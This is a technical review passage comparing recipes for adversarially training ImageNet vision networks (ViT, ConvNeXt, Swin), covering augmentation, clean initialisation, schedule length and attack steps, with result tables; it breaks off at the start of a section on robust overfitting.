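The direct evidence against heavy augmentation came from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, all adversarially trained from random weights. In October 2022, a month after the light recipe appeared, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal) reported results for an 86-million-parameter ViT-B that was trained with heavy augmentation and was the most robust ImageNet network at the time. Rebuffi and Gowal had worked on the CIFAR study that made CutMix useful by adding weight averaging.

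The ViT-B came from a purely adversarial training run that served as a baseline. The study was mainly about training one network on clean and attacked images together to raise its clean accuracy.

### A ViT-B trained for 300 epochs

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal took their settings from an existing recipe for training a ViT-B on unaltered images. They trained the network from random weights for 300 epochs with two steps of PGD, or 900 passes per image. Augmentation consisted of random crops, MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, which applied up to two operations at magnitude 9, each with a probability of 0.5. They also used label smoothing of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.3 and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. With a batch size of 4,096, each epoch had about 313 steps, so the EMA, with a decay rate of 0.9999, averaged the weights over roughly the last 32 epochs.

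The ViT-B reached 76.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% robust accuracy against AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, another strong attack. Singh and colleagues list it at 76.62% and 53.50%. Singh and colleagues' figures are probably for the 5,000 RobustBench images, while Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal tested on the full validation set. The 53.50% figure is the right one to compare with the 47.60% of XCiT-L12, the light recipe's best network. The lead is then 5.9 points, slightly less than the 6.55 in the original paper.

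From this lead, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal concluded that large models still benefit from strong augmentation in adversarial training. However, they did not train the same ViT-B with light augmentation, and XCiT-L12 also has a different architecture, trained for 110 epochs instead of 300, and used no weight averaging. The ViT-B's weight decay was 0.3, six times the canonical recipe's 0.05 and fairly close to the light recipe's 0.5. The result shows that a network can become very robust with heavy augmentation, but not how much the augmentation contributed.

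It also does not show why this run succeeded when a ConvNeXt-T had collapsed under heavy augmentation. Possible reasons include model size and the slower learning-rate warm-up that Singh and colleagues point to.

The warm-up was indeed much gentler. The learning rate took 20 epochs to reach its peak, compared with ten in the experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues. The peak was also lower after adjusting for batch size. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal set a base rate of 0.0001 and scaled it in proportion to batch size. If the base rate refers to 256 images, as is usual, it corresponds to 0.0002 at the light recipe's batch size of 512, where Debenedetti and colleagues used 0.0005. By this measure, the learning rate rose about a fifth as fast per epoch. The comparison is rough because the scaling rule was designed for SGD, not AdamW. Nobody trained a ViT-B with a steep warm-up or a small network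 with this gentle one, so these experiments don't separate the effects of warm-up and network size.

### Starting from an ordinarily trained network

Singh and colleagues got heavy augmentation to work on small networks and short schedules by starting adversarial training from a network already trained on unaltered ImageNet images. Such a network has no robustness, but it already has features that distinguish the classes, so adversarial training can begin by keeping the ones that remain useful under attack. When they tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, which has no such features, training failed.

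They tested two versions of each of three small networks: ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Isotropic ConvNeXt cuts the image into patches and passes them through a stack of identical blocks, as a ViT does, but uses convolutions instead of attention. One version of each network had the usual patch stem, a first layer that converts each patch separately into a list of numbers. The other had a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually through two to four small overlapping convolutions and adds at most 3.3% to the number of parameters.

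They downloaded published weights for the networks with a patch stem. No published weights existed for the networks with a convolutional stem, so they gave the stem random weights, copied the rest from the published network, and trained the whole network on unaltered images for another 100 epochs. All these starting networks had been trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000-class training set, so clean initialisation added no new images.

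| Network, 50 epochs | Robust accuracy, random weights, random crop | Robust accuracy, clean initialisation, random crop | Robust accuracy, clean initialisation, heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% |
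| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

Clean initialisation alone raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. ViT-S with a convolutional stem gained the most. After 50 epochs with only random crops for augmentation, its robust accuracy was already 2.5 points higher than that of the XCiT-S12 trained with the light recipe.

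A gentle warm-up can't explain why heavy augmentation now worked. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over ten epochs with a batch size of 1,392, or about 0.00037 when scaled to a batch size of 512. ConvNeXt-T had collapsed under the canonical recipe with a warm-up only slightly steeper than this.

The comparison also has limits. The published networks and those with convolutional stems had already been trained on heavily augmented images, so even the random-crop runs started from weights learned with heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues also report no adversarial runs that combine heavy augmentation with random weights for ViT-S or Isotropic ConvNeXt, so it isn't clear that heavy augmentation required the clean start on those networks.

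The passes-per-image measure leaves out the ordinary training that produces the weights for clean initialisation. The 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T took 150 passes per image and reached 46.5%, compared with 220 passes and 44.4% for the light recipe's ConvNeXt-T. But ordinary training of such a network typically takes 300 epochs, or another 300 passes per image. Researchers can avoid this extra training by downloading the starting weights, unless their architecture is new.

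### The exact settings

All the runs in the table used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05 and two steps of APGD at 4/255. The heavy augmentation step added:

- RandAugment with two operations at magnitude 9, each applied with a probability of 0.5
- MixUp with a strength of 0.8
- CutMix
- Random Erasing with a probability of 0.25
- label smoothing of 0.1
- weight averaging by EMA

These settings are close to ConvNeXt's recipe for ordinary training, but Singh and colleagues left out stochastic depth. They chose the most robust checkpoint from each run using a one-step attack on 4,000 images that do not overlap with the 5,000 RobustBench test images. This is cleaner than choosing checkpoints on the test images, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done. For larger networks they used a ten-step attack, because several checkpoints scored nearly the same under the one-step attack.

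They then applied the settings to networks with about 40 to 90 million parameters, reducing the batch size to between 756 and 1,024 images. After 50 epochs, robust accuracy was 52.32% for ConvNeXt-S, 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B and 50.02% for ViT-B. ConvNeXt-B exceeded the robust accuracy of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal's ViT-B with a sixth of the adversarial passes per image. There are no runs of these larger networks with light augmentation for comparison.

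Singh and colleagues extended the idea of an easier start to a radius of 8/255. They took networks already robust at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at the larger radius, again with heavy augmentation. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 29.6%, compared with 25.0% for the light recipe's XCiT-S12, and ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2%, compared with 28.7% for XCiT-L12. The starting networks were already more robust than the corresponding XCiTs at 4/255, so these gaps don't show how much the two-stage method or the augmentation helped.

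### Gains for ConvNeXt-T and none for the others

Adding heavy augmentation at 50 epochs raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 4.9 points with a patch stem and 5.3 with a convolutional one. For the ViT and isotropic networks, the change was between −0.4 and +0.3 points, well within sampling error. By contrast, Debenedetti and colleagues had found that XCiT-S12 lost more than nine points with heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues did not test XCiT, so it is unclear whether a clean start would have prevented this loss. They attribute the lack of a gain in the ViT and isotropic networks to the short schedule, and all four networks did improve when training went from 50 to 300 epochs.

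The gain for ConvNeXt-T overstates the benefit of heavy augmentation over the light recipe's augmentation, because the baseline used only random crops. Singh and colleagues also tried light augmentation, which adds flips and colour jitter to the crop, on two networks.

| Augmentation, 50 epochs from clean initialisation | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem: clean | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem: robust | ViT-S, convolutional stem: clean | ViT-S, convolutional stem: robust |
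|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Light | 70.2% | 45.3% | 70.1% | 43.6% |
| Heavy | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |

For ConvNeXt-T, flips and colour jitter account for 3.1 points of the 5.3-point gain in robust accuracy. The rest of the heavy step adds the other 2.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points. A 2.2-point difference on the same 5,000 images is probably real, but it comes from one run of each kind. For ViT-S, random crop did best on both measures, but the three robust accuracies are within 0.7 points of each other, so their order means little. The evidence that heavy augmentation beats light augmentation on a small network therefore comes only from ConvNeXt-T.

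These comparisons test the four methods only together. Singh and colleagues considered a full ablation beyond the scope of their study and left open whether an intermediate mixture would work better than either light or heavy augmentation.

### Attacks that the networks did not train against

Singh and colleagues also attacked each network with two kinds of perturbation not used in its training. The first has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of at most 2, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The second limits the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) to 75, which is enough to turn 75 of an image's 150,528 values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 4/255 would produce an ℓ2 length of about 6 and an ℓ1 length of about 2,360, so the new attacks allow less total change but can concentrate it on a few pixels.

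| Network, 50 epochs from clean initialisation | ℓ2 robust accuracy, random crop → heavy | ℓ1 robust accuracy, random crop → heavy | Clean accuracy, random crop → heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 42.4% → 38.1% | 18.9% → 14.9% | 69.4% → 71.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 42.4% → 47.8% | 19.7% → 24.6% | 69.1% → 69.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.3% → 36.5% | 17.0% → 17.7% | 68.0% → 64.5% |
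| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 46.2% → 47.2% | 26.9% → 28.9% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| ViT-S | 34.5% → 37.3% | 12.6% → 16.2% | 66.8% → 65.2% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 47.1% → 47.1% | 23.2% → 25.9% | 71.2% → 69.9% |

Heavy augmentation improved the two ConvNeXt-T networks' accuracy by almost the same amount against the attack they had trained on, but it had opposite effects against other attacks. With a patch stem, accuracy fell by more than four points against ℓ2 attacks and four against ℓ1 attacks. With a convolutional stem, it rose by about five points against each. A recipe that improves results on the usual measure can therefore weaken a network against other perturbations, and a small change in the first layers can reverse the effect. Singh and colleagues do not know why the convolutional stem matters so much.

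They write that heavy augmentation improved the robustness of the ViT and isotropic networks to unseen attacks. This holds for ℓ1 attacks, against which all four networks improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Against ℓ2 attacks, two improved, one got worse and one did not change.

Light augmentation produced only part of the improvement. On ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, it raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 42.4% to 45.6%, more than half of the gain from heavy augmentation, which reached 47.8%, but left ℓ1 robust accuracy at 19.6%. On ViT-S with a convolutional stem, ℓ1 robust accuracy was 23.2% with random crop, 23.4% with light augmentation and 25.9% with heavy. On both networks, the gain against ℓ1 attacks appeared only with heavy augmentation, possibly because Random Erasing and CutMix train a network not to depend on any small region of the image, where an ℓ1 attack concentrates its changes.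 Testing this would require runs with each method alone.

### Label smoothing and weight averaging

Singh and colleagues added label smoothing and EMA in the same step as the four augmentation methods, so either could have produced the gain. However, the random-crop runs may already have used both, since they are listed among the general settings as well as in the heavy-augmentation step. Singh and colleagues tested smoothing separately on two networks, with heavy augmentation and 50 epochs.

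| Label smoothing | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem: robust | ViT-S, convolutional stem: robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 44.0% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 47.3% | 44.2% |

The values for each network differ by at most 0.2 points, or ten of the 5,000 images. Removing smoothing from the finished recipe would lower ConvNeXt-T's score by 0.1 points, so smoothing does not explain a gain of 5.3 points. But MixUp and CutMix already soften the labels, so smoothing may have had little effect here. It could matter more for a network trained on random crops with hard labels.

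There is less evidence on EMA. Singh and colleagues say that it had little to no effect on robustness but give no figures. They state two decay rates, 0.999 and 0.9999, and the result is less surprising if they used the first. At 0.999, the average covers only the very end of a 50-epoch run, when the cosine schedule has brought the learning rate close to zero and the weights barely move, so the averaged network would be almost identical to the final one. An average at 0.9999 includes weights from when the learning rate was still nearly a fifth of its peak, so it could differ noticeably from the final weights.

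Either way, the ImageNet result differs clearly from CIFAR, where CutMix beat ordinary cropping only with weight averaging. On ImageNet, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robustness even though averaging apparently contributed almost nothing.

### Stronger attacks during training

Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that heavy augmentation does harm by making one-step training attacks too weak. The newer recipes all use more steps, so their stronger attacks might explain why heavy augmentation works for them. Singh and colleagues tested this by training ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem for 50 epochs, using heavy augmentation and one attack step. It reached 46.4% robust accuracy and 71.0% clean accuracy, compared with 47.5% and 69.1% for two steps. It used only 100 passes per image but was still two points more robust than the light recipe's ConvNeXt-T.

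A third step added 0.7 points to the same network in a 300-epoch run and 0.14 points to ConvNeXt-B in a 250-epoch run. The choice of attack algorithm mattered about as much as the second step. Replacing APGD with plain PGD, with two steps each, lowered the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem from 46.5% to 45.4% and raised its clean accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8%.

Results for ViT-B show a similar pattern, though the networks were trained on both clean and attacked images. In the first version of their paper, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal reported that two one-step methods left the network with no robustness because it had overfitted to the one-step attack. The published version of *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2023) attributes the failure to the step sizes recommended by the methods' inventors. With smaller steps, the two methods avoided the failure and reached 48.49%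 and 47.76% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. Training with two-step PGD gave 49.87%, and training with five-step PGD gave 50.27%.

With heavy augmentation, then, using two attack steps instead of one adds one or two points, provided the one-step attack doesn't fail outright. That is much less than the nine points XCiT-S12 lost to heavy augmentation. Weak attacks could still have hurt XCiT-S12 badly, since it started from random weights and the one-step attack was unusually ineffective against it, but heavy augmentation doesn't generally make attacks weak.

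### Swin and ConvNeXt without a clean start

A third group, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), got heavy augmentation to work in a different way. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, they compared 55 networks under many kinds of attack and image corruption, and trained some of the robust ones themselves. They trained with three steps of PGD at 4/255 and built up their recipe one setting at a time on Swin-S, a transformer of about 50 million parameters. To save computation, they ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 validation images.

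| Setting added, Swin-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 48.7% | |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% | +1.0 |
| MixUp | 76.4% | 54.9% | +5.2 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 76.9% | 55.4% | +0.5 |
| EMA | 76.6% | 55.6% | +0.2 |

With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a single score is about three points. Comparing networks on the same images reduces this error, but only the gain from MixUp is large enough to trust. The small changes from smoothing and EMA agree with what Singh and colleagues found on other networks, and they were again measured in runs that already used MixUp.

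The large gain from MixUp is surprising because MixUp had ranked well below CutMix on CIFAR and, when used alone on XCiT-N12, had lowered robust accuracy slightly and clean accuracy by almost six points. Swin-S improved on both measures. It has about sixteen times as many parameters as XCiT-N12, which fits the idea that harder images need a larger network, but the architectures and the rest of the training recipes differ too. Liu and colleagues tested MixUp only after adding RandAugment and did not try CutMix, so their results don't show which mixing method suits ImageNet better.

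They then varied weight decay with RandAugment, MixUp and label smoothing in place. Robust accuracy on Swin-S fell from 55.4% with no weight decay to 54.7% at 0.01, 54.4% at 0.05 and 53.7% at 0.1. These differences are small for a test of 1,000 images, though accuracy fell with each increase. Debenedetti and colleagues had suggested that the light recipe's strong weight decay made up for the regularisation lost by removing heavy augmentation. If so, it should stop helping once heavy augmentation is back, as it did here. Singh and colleagues also saw no benefit from raising weight decay.

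The final recipe combines RandAugment and MixUp with label smoothing of 0.1 and EMA, and uses no weight decay.

| Setting | ViT-B of 2022 | Clean-initialised networks | Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Trained on unaltered ImageNet | Random (ConvNeXt-B: apparently) |
| Heavy augmentation | RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix | RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix, Random Erasing | RandAugment, MixUp |
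| Label smoothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Epochs | 300 | 50 to 300 | 300 |
| Attack steps | 2 | Mostly 2 | 3 |
| Passes per image | 900 | Mostly 150 to 900 | 1,200 |

Liu and colleagues measured 57.3% robust accuracy for Swin-B and 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B on their 1,000 images. Singh and colleagues measured 56.16% and 55.82% for the same networks on the 5,000 RobustBench images. The smaller set seems to be slightly easier, since XCiT-L12 also scored two points higher on it (49.6% against 47.60%). The best network in Liu and colleagues' study, the larger Swin-L, reached 62.3% on the 1,000 images.

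Two versions of Swin-B give a rough comparison of light and heavy augmentation on a large network. The EasyRobust library's version, which used light augmentation and one extra form of noise, scored 48.10% on the RobustBench images, eight points below the heavily augmented version's 56.16%. Both trained with three attack steps. The number of epochs may account for part of the gap. Singh and colleagues list 90 for the EasyRobust network, though Debenedetti and colleagues had understood that it trained for 300. Other settings may also differ.

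Heavy augmentation did not guarantee a good result. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B reached only 49.7%, even on the easier images, while the ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal reached 54.15% on the full validation set. Liu and colleagues trained theirs without CutMix or weight decay. They had chosen their settings on Swin-S, and a plain ViT, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images, may need more regularisation than those settings provide.

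### How much the starting weights matter

Swin-B trained successfully from random weights, so heavy augmentation doesn't always require clean initialisation. ConvNeXt-B seems to have trained without clean initialisation as well, although two other groups had failed to train ConvNeXt-T that way. The recipe that worked was milder, since it left out CutMix, Random Erasing and weight decay, and it used a stronger attack and a larger network. Nobody has tested which of these differences prevented a collapse.

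Liu and colleagues also tried three kinds of clean initialisation in place of random weights. A Swin-B pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K reached 57.4%, compared with 57.3% from random weights, but it trained faster and was already competitive at epoch 100. A Swin-B pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images reached 55.9%. A ViT-B taken from CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, reached 42.8%, almost seven points less than a ViT-B that started from random weights.

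Extra images in the earlier training did not help Singh and colleagues either. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights instead of ImageNet weights changed robust accuracy at 50 epochs by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T and −0.4 for ViT-B. A clean start therefore seems to work by making the early phase of training easier. Longer training from random weights might make up part of the 4.5 to 9.9 points that a clean start gains at 50 epochs. The Swin-B results suggest this, but Singh and colleagues did not train any of their six networks from random weights for 300 epochs.

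Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used far more images during adversarial training itself. They trained ViT-g, a much larger transformer, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, before finishing on ImageNet. ViT-g reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy, far above every network from 2022 and 2023.

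## What 300 epochs add to a shorter schedule

Nearly all of the most robust ImageNet networks of 2022 and 2023 had trained for 250 or 300 epochs. They also differed from earlier networks in architecture, augmentation and attack steps, so their scores don't show what the extra epochs contributed. To measure that, Singh and colleagues repeated their 50-epoch runs of six small networks at 300 epochs. Both sets of runs started from ordinarily trained weights and used heavy augmentation, two attack steps and a radius of 4/255.

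| Network | Robust accuracy, 50 epochs | Robust accuracy, 300 epochs | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% | 48.6% | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 47.5% | 49.5% | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.5% | 44.2% | +5.7 | +4.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 42.1% | 45.9% | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| ViT-S | 39.2% | 44.0% | +4.8 | +4.0 |
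| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.0% | 48.1% | +4.1 | +2.6 |

Every network improved on both measures with the longer schedule. The ViT and isotropic networks, which heavy augmentation had not clearly helped at 50 epochs, improved about twice as much as ConvNeXt-T.

Lengthening the schedule from 50 to 250 epochs also improved two large networks with convolutional stems. Robust accuracy rose from 52.58% to 54.66% for ViT-B and from 54.38% to 56.14% for ConvNeXt-B. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points for ViT-B and 0.6 for ConvNeXt-B. In another pair of runs, a ConvNeXt-T that started from ImageNet-21K weights reached 46.7% with 50 epochs and 48.3% with 300. Each figure comes from a single run, and a two-point gain is only 100 of the 5,000 test images, but all nine comparisons showed a gain, which is unlikely to be chance.

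Singh and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the stack of identical blocks that ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt share. ViT-B also has that design but gained only 2.1 points, about as much as ConvNeXt-T, although ViT-B's schedule was 50 epochs shorter than ViT-S's. The gain is more closely related to a network's accuracy after 50 epochs. The two networks below 40% gained about five or six points, the two between 42% and 44% gained about four, and the four above 46% gained about two. The longer schedule may mainly help networks that are still far from their best possible accuracy.

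The extra epochs improved robustness less against attacks that the networks had not trained against. Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell for four of the six small networks, by as much as 2.8 points for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a patch stem. ConvNeXt-B lost 0.9 points against ℓ2 attacks and 1.4 against ℓ1, so its longer run improved robustness only to the kind of perturbation used in training. The two ViTs with convolutional stems improved against both attacks. ViT-S gained 3.3 points against ℓ2 and 0.8 against ℓ1, and ViT-B gained 1.9 and 0.9.

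All these figures come from the most robust checkpoint of each run. They show that a long run produces a better network at some point in training than a short run does, but not whether robust accuracy declines afterwards.

### Why harder images may need more epochs

According to Singh and colleagues, the gains arise because heavy augmentation makes the learning problem more complex, so the network needs longer to solve it. It must learn features that survive both the attack and every kind of alteration, and it sees each kind of alteration less often.

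A 50-epoch run spends its first ten epochs raising the learning rate, so the network trains on each photograph only 40 times after this warm-up. A 300-epoch run has 20 epochs of warm-up and 280 afterwards, seven times as many. At a batch size of 1,392, the longer schedule increases the total number of weight updates from about 46,000 to 276,000.

Clean accuracy supports the idea that 50 epochs were too few. After 50 epochs, heavy augmentation had lowered clean accuracy for ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with patch stems. After 300, it was 69.2% and 69.0%, above the 66.8% and 68.0% that the two networks had reached with random crop. We would expect this if the networks had not finished fitting the harder images after 50 epochs. Accuracy on the training images would test this explanation more directly, since it should be low after 50 epochs and clearly higher after 300.

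Singh and colleagues also present their gains as evidence against an earlier claim by Mo and colleagues that longer adversarial training does not help. Mo and colleagues based that claim on small datasets and doubled the schedule with only crops and flips as augmentation. Both findings can be right, because ImageNet has about 25 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10 and heavy augmentation varies each of them far more. A network therefore has more left to learn after its first 50 epochs. The ImageNet runs do show that the claim does not hold for every dataset and recipe.

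### What the extra epochs cost

Going from 50 to 300 epochs at two attack steps increases training from 150 to 900 passes per image, so the small networks took six times as much adversarial training to gain two to six points. The large networks went from 150 passes to 750. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem has four runs that used different amounts of compute.

| Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Robust accuracy | Gain per 100 extra passes |
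|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% | |
| 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% | 2.2 points |
| 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.46% | 0.26 points |
| 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.16% | 0.23 points |

Adding a second attack step was by far the best use of extra computation. After that, lengthening the schedule and adding a third step gave nearly the same gain per unit of computation. This comparison is slightly biased toward the longer schedule because the third step was added last, when further gains were probably harder to find. Singh and colleagues do not report a 50-epoch run with three steps, which would take 200 passes and show whether the third step helps more when it is added before the schedule is lengthened.

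For ConvNeXt-B, a longer schedule was a better use of compute than a third attack step. Going from 50 to 250 epochs added 1.76 points of robust accuracy for 600 more passes, or 0.29 points per 100 passes. Adding the third step took another 250 passes and gained 0.14 points, which is seven test images, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

The increase is smaller if the count includes ordinary training, which took 300 epochs for the published ConvNeXt-T weights and another 100 for the version with a convolutional stem. The short run then takes 550 passes in total and the long run takes 1,300, about 2.4 times as many.

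Better settings could match the gain from a longer schedule with far fewer passes. After 50 epochs, the clean-initialised ConvNeXt-T was already 2.1 points more robust than the ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe, with 70 fewer passes. (Singh and colleagues give the clean-initialised network's robust accuracy as 46.1% in one passage, but their tables and the stated gain of 2.1 points agree on 46.5%.) Training that network for another 750 passes added the same amount again. The initial 2.1-point advantage depended on several changes at once, including the ordinary training that the pass count omits.

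Changing the stem helped ViT-S even more. With a patch stem, the model needed 300 epochs and 900 adversarial passes to reach 44.0%. It reached the same accuracy in 50 epochs with a convolutional stem, using 150 adversarial passes and 100 passes of additional ordinary training. The longer schedule still helped after the change, so the two improvements are partly additive.

Singh and colleagues gained some robustness without further training by enlarging the test images from 224×224 to 288×288 pixels, while still allowing the attack to change each value by up to 4/255. Robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points for the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem and by 2.2 for both isotropic networks. They had expected that larger images might help the attack more than the network, since the attack has more values to change. The larger images have 65% more pixels, so the network takes more computation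 each time it is used.

### Longer training or a larger network

Multiplying passes per image by the number of operations in one forward run gives a rough common scale for comparing networks of different sizes. Singh and colleagues list the operations in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations per image. This scale omits the backward half of each pass, which adds roughly the same proportion for every network.

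| Network, convolutional stem | Epochs | GFLOPs per image | Passes × GFLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 4.60 | 690 | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 4.60 | 4,140 | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 8.79 | 1,319 | 52.42% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 15.97 | 2,396 | 54.38% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 15.97 | 11,978 | 56.14% |
| ViT-S | 50 | 4.99 | 749 | 44.0% |
| ViT-S | 300 | 4.99 | 4,491 | 48.08% |
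| ViT-M | 50 | 8.38 | 1,257 | 48.80% |
| ViT-B | 50 | 17.93 | 2,690 | 52.58% |
| ViT-B | 250 | 17.93 | 13,448 | 54.66% |

A larger network trained briefly beat a smaller one trained for longer. ConvNeXt-S was three points more robust after 50 epochs than ConvNeXt-T was after 300, and it used about a third of the adversarial computation. ViT-M used less than a third of the computation of the 300-epoch ViT-S and finished 0.7 points ahead, though that lead is too small to be sure of. ViT-B finished 4.5 points ahead of the same ViT-S with 60% of its computation.

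Counting ordinary training narrows the difference in compute but doesn't reverse it. ConvNeXt-T's new stem needed 100 epochs of ordinary training, and ConvNeXt-S's needed 50. If the published weights for both models took another 300 epochs, the totals are about 6,000 for ConvNeXt-T and 4,400 for ConvNeXt-S.

On these figures, someone with a fixed training budget should choose a larger network before lengthening the schedule. A long schedule makes more sense when the network must stay small, for example to run on a phone, because the extra training happens only once, while a larger network needs more computation every time it runs. It also makes sense when there is no larger network to move to, as with the record-setting ConvNeXt-B in this study.

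### No long runs with light augmentation

Singh and colleagues used heavy augmentation in every run they lengthened. Their results therefore show that networks trained with heavy augmentation improve with more epochs, but not that the augmentation is the reason. Showing that would require results with and without heavy augmentation on both the short and long schedules. Two of the networks have all of these except the long schedule without heavy augmentation.

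| Network, convolutional stem | Light, 50 epochs | Heavy, 50 epochs | Light, 300 epochs | Heavy, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 45.3% | 47.5% | not tested | 49.5% |
| ViT-S | 43.6% | 44.0% | not tested | 48.1% |

If ViT-S with light augmentation also gained 4.1 points from 300 epochs, it would reach 47.7%, almost the same as the heavily augmented network, and nearly all the improvement would come from training longer. If it stayed near 43.6%, the long schedule would be worthwhile only with heavy augmentation. On ConvNeXt-T, light augmentation could overtake heavy, but only if it gained more than four points from the extra epochs.

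In slides on the same study, Singh and colleagues state that heavy augmentation yields robustness gains "in particular with longer training". Testing this claim requires comparing light and heavy augmentation at 300 epochs, but the column for that comparison is empty. The claim is a reasonable guess, since a model should take longer to learn all it can from more varied images, but the existing runs fit equally well with longer training helping under any augmentation.

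How the improvement grows with training length is also unknown, because Singh and colleagues report no adversarial runs between 50 and 250 epochs. Most of the gain might have arrived by epoch 100, with a third of the computation. Testing the missing lengths would require a lot more computation, and the study already took about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours. Singh and colleagues cite a limited budget as the reason for leaving out other architectures.

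### The EasyRobust networks

Sources disagree on how long the networks in the EasyRobust library were trained, so it is unclear whether they supply the missing runs. Alibaba, the technology company that publishes the library, dates the release of its 16 adversarially trained networks to September 2022. The developers told Debenedetti and colleagues by email that they trained the networks for 300 epochs, mostly with light augmentation, though ViT-S used the canonical recipe. Singh and colleagues list ViT-S, ViT-B and Swin-B at 90 epochs, with three attack steps. Training these three networks therefore took either 360 or 1,200 passes per image.

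Alibaba's introductory documentation for the library gives the Swin-B's clean and robust accuracy, but no number of epochs for it or any other adversarially trained network, so it does not settle the disagreement. The documentation mentions 300 epochs in the title of a tutorial on RVT, a vision transformer. But Alibaba lists RVT among the networks built to withstand image corruptions and other natural changes, not among the adversarially trained ones, so the tutorial can't confirm the longer figure. The email is more direct evidence because it came from the developers, but the length of the Swin-B's training remains uncertain.

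Even if the library's networks did train for 300 epochs, the effect of the extra epochs can't be measured, because there is no shorter run of the same networks with the same settings. On the RobustBench images, the library's ViT-B has 43.02% robust accuracy. The ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained with heavy augmentation for 50 epochs (150 passes per image) has 50.02%. If the library's ViT-B trained for 300 epochs with light augmentation, the long schedule was not enough to make it competitive. But the two models may also differ in their starting weights and other settings, so the seven-point gap can't be attributed to augmentation.

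## Whether robust overfitting occurs on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues report only the best checkpoint of each 300-epoch run, so their results don't show whether the networks lost robustness before training ended. Such losses are common on CIFAR, where augmentation helped partly by reducing them. If they also occur on ImageNet, heavy augmentation could have a benefit that comparisons of peak accuracy don't show.

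Showing robust overfitting takes two measurements. Write R_test(t) and R_train(t) for robust accuracy on test and training images after epoch t, under the same attack, and T for the last epoch:

$$\text{decline} = \max_t R_{\text{test}}(t) - R_{\text{test}}(T), \qquad \text{gap}(t) = R_{\text{train}}(t) - R_{\text{test}}(t)$$

In robust overfitting, test accuracy clearly declines while training accuracy keeps rising, so the gap between them widens. The gap can also be wide when test accuracy is still improving, but more slowly than training accuracy. If both fall, the run has become unstable rather than overfitted.

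Noise inflates the measured drop in robust accuracy from the best epoch to the last, because the best of a hundred fluctuating epochs is partly luck. With heavy augmentation, accuracy on the blended and distorted training images can be lower than accuracy on ordinary test images, so a fair comparison of training and test accuracy requires attacking the original training images.

### Two ResNet-50s trained past their release

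The most direct evidence comes from Rice and colleagues, who continued training two adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50s released by another group. One network was trained against five-step PGD at 4/255, and the other against a seven-step ℓ2 attack.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Best robust accuracy (PGD) | Final robust accuracy (PGD) | Clean accuracy at best checkpoint | Final clean accuracy |
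|---|---|---|---|---|
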